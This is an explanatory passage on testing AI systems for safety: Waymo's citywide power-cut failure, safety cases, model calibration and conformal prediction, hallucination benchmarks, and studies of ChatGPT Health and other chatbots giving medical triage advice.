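The third failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. Waymo says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late.

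Suppose that 1,000 driverless cars each ask for help once every two hours. Staff who can answer 600 requests an hour can handle the resulting 500. But if a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 6,000 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 5,400 an hour.

Waymo had foreseen single dark signals and included them in the ODD, but it had not prepared its remote assistance for a citywide power cut. Testing one car at one dark junction could not have revealed the problem. Aviation engineers search for common causes of failure like this power cut. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

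### Safety cases and where the law requires them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, which for Waymo is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. The developer divides this into narrower claims about particular hazards, sets a standard for each, and attaches test results meant to show that the standard has been met. Waymo uses its safety case to justify putting cars on the road, and later uses crash comparisons to check that judgment.

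Writing out the argument makes its assumptions easier to find. A claim that cars can cross junctions safely and without blocking traffic when the signals are out might rest on the narrower claims that the software recognises an unlit signal and that an assistant responds promptly to requests for help. The second depends on how many cars request help at once, and a reviewer could challenge it before a power cut tests it. But a safety case can also contain a badly chosen claim. The self-parking car in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's study must not collide with a pedestrian "unless its velocity is zero". A car that stopped suddenly in front of a cyclist could satisfy that rule. The researchers also note that an earlier safety case for the system had no numerical measure of how much confidence its evidence justified.

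Regulators have only recently begun to make safety cases compulsory. In January 2026, a United Nations working group approved a draft global regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, and to monitor cars in service. Its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, scheduled a vote for June 2026. The UN prepared one version for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as those of the European Union, and another for countries whose authorities do not, such as the United States.

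US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which as of early 2026 did not require a safety case for automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill then before the House of Representatives, would have added that requirement. California, which issues its own permits for driverless cars, proposed a similar rule in 2025. NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears, through investigations and recalls. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold to exclude many trivial incidents. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, notes that companies do not have to report their mileage. Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

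### What restarts the count

RAND's calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo often changes its software and sometimes its sensors. Strictly, the count of test miles should restart after any change that could affect driving, or when the car moves to roads or weather outside the tested envelope. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would weaken each comparison. It evaluates each new release against preset standards before using it on the road.

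If each new release restarts the mileage count, the time needed to test it depends on the outcome being measured. Under the rule of three, a release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in less than a month. For fatal crashes, using the IIHS baseline, the release would need about 136 million miles without a death, which would take the fleet about eight months. Waymo could therefore test each major release separately for serious injuries, but the next release might replace it before the test for deaths was complete.

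Combining miles from different releases is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the last. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to today's 82%. This stable average is some evidence that Waymo's process for approving releases works, but it can still hide a fault in a rare situation, as it did with school buses.

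Driving can support this kind of calculation because crashes are fairly common, are hard to miss and usually happen within seconds of the mistake. Minor crashes also give early warning of serious ones. Few other life-or-death decisions have all these advantages. Suppose an expert makes a fatal error once in 10,000 decisions, and an AI model would make 1,000 such decisions a year. The model would need to make 30,000 decisions without a fatal error to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the expert. That would take 30 years, and someone would have to find out how each decision turned out.

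## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Thirty years is too long to wait for proof that a model matches an expert, so a developer could instead let the model decide only the cases on which it is confident and pass the rest to a person. This works only if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does, which did not happen in one US Air Force test.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Simpson said that when the Air Force switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program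 was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. Defense One does not give the number of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the report does not show which change lowered the accuracy. It does show that distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy but not its confidence. If the program was about 90% confident throughout, a rule to abstain below 80% would have prevented almost none of its errors.

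### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar levels into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

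ECE = Σ [*n*(*b*)/*n*] × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n*(*b*) is the number of cases in bin *b*, *n* is the total, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The following table shows the calculation for 20 invented diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
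| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125 in the usual notation. The model's average confidence is 77.5% and its overall accuracy is 75%, so comparing only these averages would make it look almost perfectly calibrated. Its underconfidence in the last row offsets much of its overconfidence in the others when the rows are averaged.

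ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of all answers that the model got wrong with high confidence. At a 90% cut-off, the table contains two such answers, or 10%.

Small tests also tend to exaggerate the ECE. Five answers given at 70% confidence cannot be exactly 70% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of at least 10 points in that row.

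### Overconfidence on the cases that kill

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients with chest pain and states 95% confidence every time. Of these, 970 have common conditions, and the model is right about 945 of them. The other 30 have a torn aorta, which often kills without prompt surgery, and the model is right about only five. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its stated confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though its accuracy is only 17% for the patients in most danger.

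This model's confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless to a doctor, because it is the same for every patient. A useful model must also discriminate, meaning that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

A developer can expose the problem by measuring accuracy separately for torn aortas. As with the landing camera in low sun, this requires many examples of a rare condition. Even to support a miss rate of no more than 5%, the model must catch 60 torn aortas in a row.

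### What abstention gains and costs

For a model that can abstain, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

The table shows four points on such a curve for an invented model and 1,000 cases. The last column assumes that a doctor takes every case the model declines and gets 10% of them wrong.

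| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Coverage | Model's errors | Risk | Correct answers withheld | Errors by model and doctor together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 80% | 30 | 3.8% | 130 | 50 |
| 95% | 60% | 8 | 1.3% | 308 | 48 |
| 99% | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 502 | 62 |

The doctor alone would also make 100 errors, so at the best threshold shown here the two together make fewer than half as many as either would alone. A stricter threshold can increase errors. Raising it from 95% to 99% gives the doctor another 200 cases, of which the doctor gets 20 wrong and the model would have got six wrong.

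The gain depends on how well the doctor handles the cases the model declines. If the doctor got 20% of them wrong, total errors at the 95% threshold would be 88, not 48. The risk figures are also estimates. Two errors in 400 answers give an upper confidence bound of about 1.6%, three times the observed rate, and the evidence is weaker if the developer used the same cases to choose the threshold.

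If confidence carries no information, the curve is flat. This model's risk would then be 10% at every coverage, and abstaining would only create work for the doctor.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a correct answer is worth one point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means

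*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a model's answer is worth acting on only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, that threshold rises to 99%, and the model has to be well calibrated at the very top of its confidence range. Few tests contain enough errors in that range to check whether it is.

### How conformal prediction works

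Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does not need the model to be calibrated. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The usual version has four steps.

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not learn from. In this invented example there are nine past patients.
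2. Record the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. Suppose these are 97%, 95%, 90%, 88%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 30% and 10%.
3. Decide how often the set should contain the right answer, here 80%. Multiply this by the number of patients plus one, and round up if necessary. That gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth-highest probability, 30%, becomes the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 30%.

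If the model assigns a 92% probability to indigestion, the list contains only indigestion. If it assigns 48% to indigestion and 35% to a heart attack, the list contains both, and the clinic can treat the patient as a possible emergency.

If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the other nine, the probability the model gives to that patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. The list includes the diagnosis if it ranks in the top eight, so it has an 80% chance of being included. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces longer lists.

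To guarantee 99%, the developer needs data from at least 99 past patients, and to guarantee 99.99%, at least 9,999. With fewer, the only way to meet the guarantee is to list every possible diagnosis.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested the method on two open-weight language models, using multiple-choice medical questions. The sets met their guarantee in every setting, but they were informative only when the model was accurate. Abstention helped substantially only for the more accurate model. Both models were strongly overconfident at first. The author removed most of the calibration error by adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer ranks highest.

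### When the new cases are different

The counting argument fails if new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose a target recogniser's calibration set has 80 images taken at an oblique angle and 20 taken from overhead. The cut-off excludes the right answer for four of the oblique images and five of the overhead ones, a miss rate of 9%, which is within a target of 10%. If half the images in service are taken from overhead, the miss rate rises to 15%.

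Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction in 2019, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It weights each calibration case by how much more or less common that type of case has become. Overhead images have gone from 20% to 50%, so each counts 2.5 times, and each oblique image counts 0.625 times. The weighted misses are now

(4 × 0.625) + (5 × 2.5) = 15

out of a total weight of 100, which matches the true miss rate. The developer then lowers the cut-off until the weighted misses are within the target. (The full method also adds the new image's own weight to the total and counts it as a miss, to be safe.)

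To use the correction, the developer has to know the new mix of cases. The method also assumes that a missile seen from a given angle looks the same as before, so it cannot handle concept shift. If the calibration set contains no overhead images, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

Even when its assumptions hold, conformal prediction guarantees nothing about any particular patient or target. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses in every 1,000 patients with chest pain, and if 30 of those patients have torn aortas, all 30 could be among the misses.

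A guarantee for each patient would need past cases just like that patient, but a detailed medical record is practically unique. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can provide such a guarantee in general without making the prediction sets too large to be useful.

Developers can get a stronger guarantee for diagnoses they already worry about by setting a separate cut-off for each. If they calibrate the cut-off for torn aortas only on past patients who had one, they can ensure that the diagnosis appears on the list for 90% of such patients. The guarantee holds even if torn aortas become more or less common, as long as the model's data on patients who have them stays similar to the data used for calibration. However, the diagnosis will also appear on the lists of many patients who don't have it. The guarantee is still an average over everyone with a torn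 aorta, so the model could miss every patient whose symptoms are unusual.

### Medical tests of language models

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a number or by reading its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter "B" is its confidence in answer B.

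In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The models could also partly predict which questions they would get right. But in 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that later training could worsen calibration. On part of a general-knowledge test, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 after it learned to predict text and 0.074 after further training to make it a helpful assistant.

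In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Every model tended to be overconfident, especially the small ones, and the smallest had average calibration errors above 40 points. Token probabilities were more accurate for every model by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). For GPT-4o, the best model, the score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. Token probabilities are also harder to use for open-ended advice, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

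*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared medical specialties. Six models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 specialties and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
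| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, the ECE ran from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of that spread may come from the questions, because the right answers in preventive medicine are more open to dispute and each specialty had only 100 questions. Underconfidence also raises the ECE, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten.

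Exam questions always include the right answer among the options, but a real patient's record may lack the information needed to find it. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection that Boie and colleagues used. In one experiment they added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-5, which was right 82% to 84% of the time, stayed slightly underconfident. The other models were overconfident, but this is weak evidence of a fault in them, because the warnings did not remove anything from the questions and a model could ignore them without harm.

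The researchers' other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models varied widely in how often they chose the replacement, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. The test is harder than the first but slightly unfair, because a doctor who knew the answer would notice that it was missing from the list but would not necessarily lack information about the patient.

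Such overconfidence can make abstention ineffective. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that in a 2025 test on China's nursing licence exam, GPT-4o got 71 of 237 questions wrong and gave 67 of those 71 answers with a confidence score of 8 or more. If it had abstained below 8, it would have declined five questions and its error rate would have fallen only from 30% to 29%, which is close to a flat risk-coverage curve.

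### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, provides a more current comparison. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures whether models decline to answer when they don't know a fact. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including health and law, and each has one short, exact answer. The models cannot search the web or use other tools. They are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

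The company's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model failed to answer correctly. All of these questions have answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

In November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, and only three of the 36 models tested gave more correct than incorrect answers. The current version, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 54 more correct than incorrect answers per 100 questions. The best of the 36 models in the original test had about five more.

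The rates still vary widely. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates differ from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The published scores allow a rough estimate of coverage and risk for three of the models if partly correct answers are ignored.

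| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 83% | About 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon attempted only half the questions and was wrong on about one answer in 25. Which model is more useful depends on how serious a mistake would be. In 2025, the test's main score gave one point for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer, so a model could expect to gain by answering whenever it was more than 50% sure. Many other benchmarks deduct nothing for wrong answers, so guessing can only help a model's score. Jackson and colleagues cite Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that this scoring is one reason models guess.

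A model's reported hallucination rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, changed this to 2% within hours, and later revised it again. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on its own test.

Tests of factual recall give only partial evidence about a model's judgment. A model that declines to guess a date may still be overconfident about a scan or a patient's story, where the difficulty lies in unfamiliar or missing information. AA-Omniscience does not test whether a model detects that a case is unlike its training data, which is where the Air Force's program failed. It also penalizes all wrong answers equally and does not penalize abstaining, although doing nothing in an emergency can be fatal. A model that is 70% sure a patient's chest pain is harmless should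 advise emergency care rather than reassure the patient or decline to answer, because the other 30% may include a heart attack.

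## ChatGPT Health tested on medical emergencies

A chatbot that gives medical advice has to judge how soon a person needs care, which doctors call triage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it told people to go to hospital when they needed to. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the chatbot advised less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage) in 52% of emergencies.

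### How the researchers built the test

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each as a message from a patient. One version of each scenario gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 cases. The message asked for a short explanation, a confidence level and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
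- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three of the study's doctors set the reference answers by independently choosing a level for each case, using published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For half the cases, including a suspected blood clot in the leg, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

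The researchers also varied four factors that should not affect the right answer: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This gave 16 conditions for each case and 960 responses in all, each from a new conversation.

### Where the advice held and where it failed

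The main results come from the 30 cases with a single right answer.

| Right advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

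Over-triage of the mildest cases did little harm, since ChatGPT Health usually suggested an appointment and never sent these patients to the emergency department. It over-triaged them in 34% of responses when given test results and in 95% when not, and most people asking from home have no test results.

One of the two emergencies was an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler had not stopped. In the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted the rise but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses. The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in five of 32 responses, all in the version with blood tests, where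 it called the condition early or mild and cited the results that were normal.

In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta), it made no such error in 128 responses.

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the data are consistent with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients. In cases with two acceptable answers, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%, although 30 of those 32 changed responses were still acceptable.

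ChatGPT can also show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. For a 27-year-old who had considered an overdose, it appeared in all 16 conversations that left out test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted, with the banner appearing more often for patients who had not identified a method of suicide than for those who had. But the counts in the study's supplement give nearly equal rates of 20% and 17%, so the evidence that the banner appears inconsistently is much stronger than the evidence that the pattern is inverted.

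### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 16 variants of a case are nearly the same question, so the answers tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*(eff) = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same scenario. The effective sample size, *n*(eff), falls from the number of responses when *ρ* is 0 to the number of scenarios when *ρ* is 1. For the 64 emergency responses, *m* is 32 and *ρ* is about 0.67, so *n*(eff) is about 3. The 64 responses therefore provide about as much information on emergencies in general as three unrelated cases would.

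The good results call for the same caution, because the 128 responses on textbook emergencies came from only four scenarios. If the responses were independent, the rule of three would put the upper confidence bound on the miss rate at 2.3%. Treating each scenario as a single observation raises the bound to 53%.

The headline under-triage rate also depends largely on the choice of cases. Pooling the textbook emergencies with the other two lowers it from 52% to 17%. In a small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini advised hospital care for all five emergencies. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency among its users.

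### Whether a patient could use the results as an envelope

ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies and moderately urgent cases, but badly on trivial complaints and emergencies that develop gradually. Patients cannot use this pattern to judge when to trust its advice, because they would first need to know their diagnosis and its urgency, which is what they are trying to find out.

An operating envelope needs conditions that patients can check before they use the chatbot. Most people with asthma or type 1 diabetes know that they have it, so OpenAI could warn them not to rely on the chatbot during an attack or a spell of high blood sugar. This would cover both failures, but they are known only because the researchers happened to test those two illnesses, and nobody knows how many others need the same warning.

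The patient can also see the chatbot's answer. In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It gave 576 responses in the 18 scenarios for which the doctors considered emergency care necessary or acceptable, and only two advised waiting longer than that. A patient could therefore treat "within 24 to 48 hours" as a possible emergency and phone a doctor or nurse at once. This rule would have caught every missed emergency in the study, but also led to many unnecessary calls. It is probably the most usable operating envelope supported by the data, but it rests on few scenarios, a fixed answer format and a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

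### OpenAI's reply and the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI had also said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond to the second point that people will use it for triage anyway. The first point is stronger, because their prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question, which made scoring easy but ruled out a conversation.

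In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 cases without the added comments and obstacles. They also rewrote each case the way an ordinary patient would write it, keeping the facts the same. Two AI models converted the free-text answers into letters.

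| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Ordinary patient's | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Ordinary patient's | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Much of the 50% comes from how the answers were scored. A typical answer told the asthma patient to be seen that day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the AI judges scored this as C, which allows a wait of up to two days. In 60% of free-text answers, the advice also depended on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. But each format produced new answers, so the experiment cannot separate a change in scoring from a change in the advice.

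Answer format does not always affect accuracy in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in every free-text answer but in at most 24% of forced-letter answers. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found that free text raised accuracy for a small open model and lowered it for a larger one from the same family. They could detect signs of an emergency equally well in the models' internal activity in both formats, which suggests that the format mainly affects how a model chooses its answer, not how it reads the case.

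The critics also question the reference answer for asthma, because their reviewing clinician did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department. Without the asthma case, the under-triage rate falls to five in 32, or 16%. The objection is strongest for the version with symptoms only, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the measurements that pointed to respiratory failure but kept the same answer. It is weaker for the version with measurements, where all six newer models always chose the emergency department when they had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health chose it in only three of 16 responses, which looks like a real weakness in the product.

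Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. On the original prompts, the six models were 82% accurate, against 80% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 messages. When the researchers restored the added comments and obstacles to the symptoms-only diabetic ketoacidosis case, GPT-5.2 advised emergency care in all 16 conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight conditions without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight that included such a comment. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots had reported high confidence in every one, so a confidence threshold would not have caught them.

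OpenAI has changed the product considerably since January. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when people need urgent care, and that a panel of doctors rated its responses above those written by other doctors. It does not give a rate of missed emergencies to compare with the 52%. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the general US release in July, with a stronger model for paying users.

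### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI tracks its progress partly with HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria developed by 262 doctors in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, with a median of 11 according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a response meets each one.

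This design allows free-text answers on a wide range of topics, but the score can hide a fatal omission. Suppose advice to call an ambulance is worth 10 points and ten other criteria are worth two points each. A response that meets the other ten but never mentions an ambulance scores 20 out of 30, or 67%. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not formally tie its criteria or their weights to medical evidence.

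*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors disagreed about whether a response met a marking criterion in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Disagreement was more common when the conversation lacked information the doctors needed. The AI marker agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with each other, so replacing it with a doctor would not remove the disagreement.

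HealthBench can show whether one model generally gives better health answers than another, and its conversations can also be used for a narrower test. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 453 conversations that doctors had sorted into emergencies (139), possible emergencies that depended on further facts (180) and non-emergencies (134). If a model recognised all 139 emergencies, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 2.2%, assuming the conversations were independent and representative. The Mount Sinai study has too few emergencies to support such a claim, but it tested the product the public was using and found specific failures that an average score could conceal.

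### Building a test for one use

A domain-specific evaluation is a test built from the cases, errors and consequences of one use. For medical triage, the evaluators would ideally sample from the messages people actually send and add examples of rare emergencies. To support a claim that the system misses no more than 1% of emergencies, they would need to test it on about 300 distinct emergencies and find no misses. Sixteen variants of one asthma attack would not count as 16 distinct emergencies, but they would still show what makes the advice change.

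The score also has to reflect that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency. Model X misses one of them and over-triages 294 others. Model Y misses five and over-triages only 98. Model Y triages about 90% of users correctly, and Model X about 70%. If a missed emergency does as much harm as *c* unnecessary visits, the total harm is 294 + *c* for Model X and 98 + 5*c* for Model Y. Model X is therefore safer whenever *c* is above 49, despite its much lower accuracy. Evaluators have to choose *c* before they see the results, or they can pick a value that favours the model they prefer.

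Test cases can also lose their value through contamination, when a model has seen the questions or answers in training. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their cases, which lets other researchers check the work but also lets the cases enter the training data of later models. A high score on those cases in 2027 would be weaker evidence than the same score in January 2026. One remedy is to keep some cases private, as with 134 of the items in CARE-Bench, another triage test.

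### People using chatbots

A case written by a doctor usually contains the facts that matter, but real patients may leave them out. Models are poor at noticing such gaps when they have to choose an action at once. You et al. tested five models on CARE-Bench, which reveals a patient's story in stages. At 37 of the 135 stages tested, the right action was to ask for more information. The best model recognised ten of these and the worst none. When the researchers asked one model separately whether it had enough information, it correctly answered no at 36 of the 37 stages, but it also wrongly answered no at 54 of the other 98.

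In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people assess medical scenarios with help from an LLM. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten newly written scenarios, which no model could have seen in training. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, mostly web searches and health websites.

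| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were significantly less likely to name a relevant condition.

In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Users' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models' suggestions did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance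 at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

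The models date from 2024, and OpenAI told OPB that it had since corrected some of the problems. Better models may ask for missing facts more often, but users would still have to understand the advice and act on it. Tests therefore need to evaluate the model and its user together, much as the maker of a cockpit warning has to show that pilots will recognise it and respond in time.

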